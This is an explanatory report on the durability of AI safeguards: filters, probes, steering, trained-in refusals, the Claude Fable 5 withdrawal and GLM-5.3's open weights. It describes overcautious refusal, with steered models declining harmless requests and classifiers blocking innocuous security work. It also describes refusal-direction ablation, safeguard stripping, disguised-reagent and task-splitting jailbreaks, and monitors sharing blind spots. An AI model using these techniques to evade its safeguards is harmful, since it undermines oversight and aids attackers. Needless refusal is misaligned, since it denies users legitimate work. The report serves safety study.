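# How long AI safeguards last: filters and activation steering compared with trained-in safety

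## Where a safeguard sits and who can remove it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A model capable enough to help a student with chemistry and programming can also help someone make a poison or break into a network, so developers, the companies that train models, add safeguards. Some safeguards consist of further training to refuse harmful requests. Others monitor or alter the model's internal calculations while it runs, and still others are filters around the model that block certain questions and answers.

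How long a safeguard lasts depends a good deal on where it sits. A filter on a company's server does not protect a copy of the model that runs elsewhere. Learned refusals are stored in the weights, so they are copied with the model, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Models also rarely stay as they were when tested. Developers replace them with new versions, customers train them further on their own data, and engineers compress them to save memory. Some developers also publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", which means anyone can download, run and change it.

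### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat application, an input filter usually checks the text before it reaches the model. The filter is typically a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels a request or answer as allowed or blocked. Software then places a system prompt before the question. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from the business that built the application, and the user normally can't see it.

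The model uses its weights to turn the combined text into activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation. The calculation runs through many layers and ends in a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. An output filter reads the answer as it grows and can stop it from reaching the user.

A model's weights stay the same across requests, while its activations are computed anew for each one. Trained-in safety is safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, that training has stored in the weights. An inference-time safeguard works while the model runs, without changing the weights. Some of these safeguards, such as filters and system prompts, sit outside the model and together make up the wrapper. Others work inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead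 of text, and activation steering changes activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards refusal.

Commercial systems combine several of these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, describes a fast classifier that checks every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a second model, which compares the answer with a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds probes that read the model's activations. If the probes find signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check is complete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists a further layer that detects abuse after the fact.

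*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a system in which a probe first screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. That stage reads the question and answer together because attackers had got the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, and such an answer looks innocent without its question. The probe comes first because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway, so it needs little extra computation. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required, while the newer system adds about 1%.

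### Refusal training and the refusal direction

Refusals come from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or have people or other models rate its answers and then train it to make the preferred ones more likely. They also train against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. This training slightly shifts a great many weights, which then make a refusal the likely continuation, and it leaves no list of forbidden topics inside the model.

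*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, depended largely on one direction in the model's activations. The activations at any point in the calculation form a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in which those numbers rise and fall together. The team identified each model's refusal direction by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they suppressed this pattern, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to fulfil them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. Suppressing the direction changed other abilities little, and the team showed that an equivalent change can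 be made permanently in the weights.

Later research found that the single-direction account of refusal was too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (*Geometry of Refusal*, 2025) reports regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and finds a different direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much, apparently because the different kinds share a common core. Refusal therefore still depends on a small part of what the model computes, which matters for durability because anyone with access to the model's internals can alter that part.

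### Sorting safeguards by where they are stored

A safeguard's name is a poor guide to where it sits. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of training, although the name suggests something that intervenes at run time, as an electrical circuit breaker does. The training adjusts a small set of added weights until the activations that accompany harmful answers no longer resemble those of the original model, while a second term in the training objective keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original. When the resulting model starts on a harmful answer, it tends to become incoherent. The method uses no monitor and requires no extra computation at run time.

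The same team also tested a run-time version, in which a probe trained on the same data halts the answer as soon as the activations look harmful. Across five test conditions on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) was 32.6% with ordinary refusal training, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with the trained-in method. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the simulated attackers did not know about it. The two safeguards use the same idea and have fairly similar scores, but only the trained-in one is copied along with the weights.

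*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a model by what they change: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. It lists reversibility as an advantage of steering, since an operator can switch steering on and off, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. Reversibility helps someone adapting a model to a new task, but whether it is an advantage in a safeguard depends on who the operator is, because a safeguard does not protect against an operator who can switch it off.

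The system prompt and text filters are part of the wrapper around the model, while probes and steering are part of the software that runs it. Refusal training and circuit breakers are built into the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also puts its safeguard in the weights, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

### Who controls each layer

Four parties can be involved with a model: the developer who trains it, a modifier who alters it, a host who distributes or serves it, and a deployer who uses it in a product. In a hosted app such as ChatGPT, one company is the developer, host and deployer, and may also be the modifier. The roles are split between companies when other businesses use the model through a programming interface (API) or fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and most of all when they download it.

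| Layer | Hosted app | Programming interface | Hosted fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer | Developer; the deployer can add more | Developer, who can also screen the training data | Whoever runs the copy |
| System prompt | Developer | Mostly the deployer | Mostly the deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Probes and steering | Developer | Developer | Developer, who may have to retune them for the altered model | Whoever runs the copy |
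| Weights, including trained-in safety | Developer | Developer | Customer, through the developer's service and under its rules | Whoever holds the copy |
| Repair or withdrawal after release | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

Even when the developer controls everything, a safeguard's coverage can depend on which interface is used. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond what the user asked for, but not in one older programming interface, which does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. In a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert about certain requests but cannot pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next.

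A hosted fine-tuning service is a middle case, because the customer changes the weights without holding them. The developer can therefore inspect the training examples, add safety examples, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that these defences depend on central control over fine-tuning and have no equivalent once the weights are public. They also note that researchers have built training data that evades these services' screening.

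Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer no longer controls that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for anyone who holds the model to disable. The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it served itself, after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

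Leaving out a system prompt can make a model fulfill more harmful requests. Arditi's team tested models whose refusal direction they had disabled. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fulfilled 22.6% of harmful requests with its standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. For a Qwen model of the same size, the prompt didn't help (79.2% with it, 74.8% without), so a deployer cannot assume that a system prompt will make up for disabled refusals.

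Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company chooses which filters to install. It does not have to build them from scratch, because OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can run to check text against a written policy. But the developer of the underlying model has no technical means of making the host use any filter.

### Jailbreaks, removal and ordinary change

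Developers and journalists often call a safeguard "robust" without saying what it withstands. Safeguards face three kinds of strain, and resisting one is little evidence of resisting the others. A user who can only type may try a jailbreak. Someone with access to the model's weights or activations can try to remove the safeguard altogether. Tamper resistance is how well the safeguard withstands such deliberate changes. A business may also weaken a safeguard unintentionally when it fine-tunes the model on customer-service records or quantizes it, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory.

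Circuit breakers show that a safeguard can resist most attacks and still be removable. Zou and colleagues used them to cut the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, which were mostly jailbreaks but included some attacks on the model's internals. Hossain and colleagues later tried to strip the safeguards from 21 open-weight models, including a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. They used nine methods and accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the method that worked best against each. A developer could therefore truthfully report the 3.8% figure while releasing a model whose protection can be removed by someone determined to modify it.

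Fine-tuning and quantizing the main model cannot damage an external text filter, because the filter doesn't use that model's weights. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same safeguards with two models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The three safeguards that read only text blocked exactly the same shares of prompts on both. A probe in the middle layers blocked none of one set of attack prompts on Vicuna and 49% of the corresponding set on Llama 2. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because the patterns they detect differ between models. A text filter therefore keeps working after a change of model that would make a probe useless, provided that whoever runs the new model keeps the filter switched on.

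Trained-in refusals are exposed to all three strains, though not equally. Resistance to jailbreaks has clearly improved. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests used prompts sent to OpenAI's own copies of the models, so they do not predict how well the refusals would survive further training. Hossain and colleagues treat accidental weakening through harmless fine-tuning as a separate threat.

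### What two layers are worth together

Developers stack safeguards to compensate for the weaknesses of each one, a strategy known as defence in depth. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual reasoning is that if two layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure rates.

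In an invented example, a model's trained-in refusals let through 20% of harmful requests, and a classifier misses 5%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model would answer 200. If the failures are independent, the classifier would miss 10 of those 200, so 1% of the original requests would get past both safeguards.

Real failures may coincide more often than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rule for two safeguards that see the same input. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the failures,

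$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are standard deviations, which measure how much each safeguard's result varies between requests. At $\rho = 0$ the second term is zero, leaving the simple product. With failure rates of 20% and 5%, $s_1$ is 0.4 and $s_2$ is about 0.218. Their product is about 0.087, so a modest correlation of 0.2 adds 1.7 percentage points, raising the total from 1% to 2.7%. The worst case is 5%, when the model would answer every request the classifier misses. The table shows how many of the 1,000 requests succeed, assuming that a model without refusals answers everything and that the classifier still misses 5%.

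| Safeguards in place | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.2 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifier | 10 | 27 | 50 |
| Refusals only | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Classifier only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the two safeguards fail independently, successful requests become 20 times as common without the classifier and five times as common without the refusals. If they overlap completely, losing the refusals changes nothing while the classifier stays, because the classifier catches every request they stop. The refusals would still be worth having as a reserve, because if the classifier were then lost too, 1,000 requests would succeed instead of the 200 that would get through with the refusals in place.

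*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures how often a model and its monitors fail on the same requests. It tested the model Gemma-4-31B and seven classifiers and probes on 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, plainly and bluntly. With plain wording, Gemma answered 71 of the requests at least once in eight tries, and the classifier Qwen3Guard missed about 11% of all 647. If these failures had been independent, roughly 8 requests would have got past both. About 22 did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between the failures. When the requests were worded indirectly, with no attacker optimising them, Gemma answered 340, and every monitor caught a smaller share of these than of the requests Gemma refused. Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, caught 4% of the requests Gemma answered and 26% of those it refused.

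Karne traces the overlap to a shortcut shared by the model and the monitor, which both treat explicit wording as the sign of harm. In one test, he left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations as blunter wording would have. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 26%. Adding more monitors helped little because they had the same blind spot. Retraining the classifier on all three wordings helped much more, raising the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%.

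Layers that share training data, base models, policies or infrastructure tend to fail together, as *SAGE* (2026) argues. Adding layers cannot reduce the joint failure rate below the rate of failures common to all of them. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

Failure rates also depend on the safeguard and the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around the Vicuna model, one at a time, and tested each against an automated attacker that succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. One classifier cut that to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the same classifier 19% of the time. A host running all seven safeguards could remove those five with little effect, but would lose nearly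 all the protection by removing the classifier.

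## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with and without its classifiers

Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered the same model in two forms, one with strong classifiers and one with some of them switched off. Because the weights are identical, comparing the two gives a good idea of what the classifiers contribute. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both because researchers had found a way past the classifiers.

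### Two products from one set of weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations that defend widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model more widely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a successor in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

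Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products shows how much capability the cybersecurity classifiers block. In one test, a model had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8, the next model down, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 because its classifiers consistently fired on such tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore puts Fable 5's cybersecurity ability at nearly the same level as Opus 4.8's.

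The classifiers made no such difference on harmful requests in general. On a set of requests covering 16 policy areas, from drugs to violent extremism, Fable 5 gave harmless answers 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%. Most of the protection against these requests comes from refusals trained into the weights that the two products share.

### What the classifiers block

Fable 5 uses the two-stage design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe in front of a separate language model. The "constitution" is a set of written rules for what to allow and block. Anthropic writes training examples from these rules and trains the classifier on them, so Anthropic can change the policy by rewriting the rules and retraining a small model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic started with a collection of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then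 added attacks generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

A classifier may also need time to recognise an attack during a long task. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

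| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
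| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Tasks in the high-risk category are part of security professionals' daily work. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with whose permission, and a classifier with access only to the conversation can't verify either.

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the system passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Businesses that use the API have to set up this handover themselves. After a false alarm in the apps, the user therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes strict classifiers easier to tolerate. Opus 4.8 is hardly harmless either, as CyberScoop described its cybersecurity abilities as impressive but not unique.

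### The safety margin

A classifier of this kind typically gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. Suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and that each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold $t$,

$$\text{share of harmful requests missed} = \Phi(t-3), \qquad \text{share of harmless requests blocked} = 1-\Phi(t)$$

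where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table applies this to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. In its last row, retraining has raised the average score of harmful requests to 4.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 16 | 225 |
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1,571 |
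| Retrained | 2 | 2 | 225 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops 14 more harmful requests and blocks 1,346 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the people blocked at either setting have done nothing wrong. Retraining reduces missed harm by the same amount without the extra false alarms, but it takes longer than moving a threshold, which an operator can do at once.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin also makes jailbreaks less effective. In the example, disguising every harmful request so that its score drops by 1 raises the original classifier's misses from 2 to 16 at the lower threshold, and from 16 to 50 at the higher one.

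Users immediately noticed the classifiers blocking harmless requests, even though Anthropic's early data showed them triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media in *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

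The margin was wider still in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, judging that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a retrained classifier that cut handovers on biology by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results, and then checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

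False alarms also depend on whether users can see a safeguard. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards hidden from users, then reversed the decision within days. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's apology. Anthropic had reasoned that attackers can probe a visible safeguard and learn to avoid it, so a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer people. It called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that making them visible would cause more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

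### Tests before the release

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It planned to repair them whenever somebody published a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. It thought narrower jailbreaks, which unlock one or a few tasks, were unavoidable.

The strongest evidence for the safeguards came from a test with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without refusals. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do, so the failures reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

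In a public competition with prizes for jailbreaks, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks. The competition was less informative than one might expect from its size, because participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Unlike the automated attacker, they also could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

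The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards and got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. Anthropic published these findings when it released Fable 5.

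### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its motive for telling officials remains unclear. *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, from IBTimes UK, cites a Politico source who suggested the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

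The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order also cut off Mythos 5's vetted users, who already worked without the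 cybersecurity safeguards and so did not need a bypass.

### The dispute over the bypass

Neither side disputes that Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The administration treated the bypass as a security matter because of the model behind the classifiers. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on X, which Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said that officials had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He also said the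 government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. All eight models it names for the exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

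Anthropic also objected to the standard the government applied. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers may not have found everything the technique could make the model do. Anthropic maintains that the technique reached only one borderline behaviour inside the safety margin. That assessment comes from the company with the most to lose, though the government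 lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with Anthropic for two weeks.

### Repair from the centre

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how the classifier would handle a different one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as the threshold example would predict.

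The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but doesn't describe the test design or give numbers. Taken at face value, this verdict covers the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. The verdict is consistent with that bypass if CAISI, like Anthropic, regards a narrow bypass as compatible with strong protection, but it is harder to reconcile with the order of 12 June.

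On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic could stop the model for all users within hours and repair the safeguard within three weeks, because every request runs through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The same control lets it lift safeguards for chosen customers, as it does with Mythos 5. But a thief who obtained the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5, with its trained-in refusals but without the classifiers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 and run it without such classifiers.

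A model's capabilities can also leak even if its weights do not. Someone who collects enough of Fable 5's answers can train another model on them, and that model may acquire some of the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic therefore included a classifier against this technique, which is called distillation.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments have no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

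Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth counts how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization reflects how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is highest when the technique is already public and lowest when finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted tester keeps it confidential.

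The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can then raise it, for instance when no quick repair exists, but cannot lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would rate CJS-0.

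By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The draft therefore favors Anthropic's side of the June argument. An official worried about what else the technique might unlock would care about its breadth, but breadth doesn't count in the assessment when the demonstrated gain is zero. The rule also makes the seriousness of a gap in one company's classifiers depend on what other companies release. As weaker and open-weight models improve, the same gap matters less, and closing it provides less protection.

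### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again with identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair, Fable 5.1 now lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the search in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source. The change allows much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain in June. The new classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model released in between.

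The classifiers now restrict a model that is better at producing exploits. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98% of attempts, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Flagged requests still fell back to Opus 4.8.

Outside testers again found no universal jailbreak. The company Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one by splitting the work into individually permissible requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. Still, these sessions point to a limit of any classifier that judges one conversation at a time, because the overall goal never appeared in the requests to Fable 5.1.

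Trained-in safety declined slightly in the same upgrade. In tests without classifiers or a system prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmless answer fell from 97.1% with Mythos 5 to 94.7% with the new model. In Anthropic's app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 99.5%. The system prompt therefore made up for the decline, but only for people who used the model through the app or a product with a similar prompt.

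Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the Mythos version. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, while biology requests go to Opus 5.

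The latest version also changes who holds the data for after-the-fact monitoring. In June Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. For business customers who do not want a supplier to store their data, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. For these customers the classifiers stay in place, but Anthropic does not have the stored record it wanted for finding new jailbreaks.

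## GLM-5.3 and trained-in refusal after the weights are public

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, publishes the weights of its GLM language models, so anyone can run them without Z.ai's servers. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks and then published them. The only safeguard that came with each official copy was the refusals Z.ai had trained into the weights, and altered copies without those refusals appeared within days.

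### Two weeks of partner testing

Security researchers were already worried about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long, multi-step tasks for roughly half the running cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it lower, putting its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI still thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

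Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so capable that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that initially reserved the most sensitive functions for these partners and verified users.

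In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws in code, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

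After a two-week restriction, Z.ai released the weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

### What a delay can achieve

While a developer holds the only copy of the weights, it can retrain the model, limit who uses it or decide not to publish it. Outside testers can look for weak refusals, and defenders can use the model to find flaws in common software before attackers have it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), published within three days of the announcement, reports that Z.ai's partners found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium to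 high risk. The testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech.

Two weeks is little time to fix that many flaws. Somebody has to write and test each patch, and users then have to install it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders a longer lead. Its partners had the model for four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

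The length of such a lead depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and that gap is shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer of open-weight models can extend this lead only by delaying release, which achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

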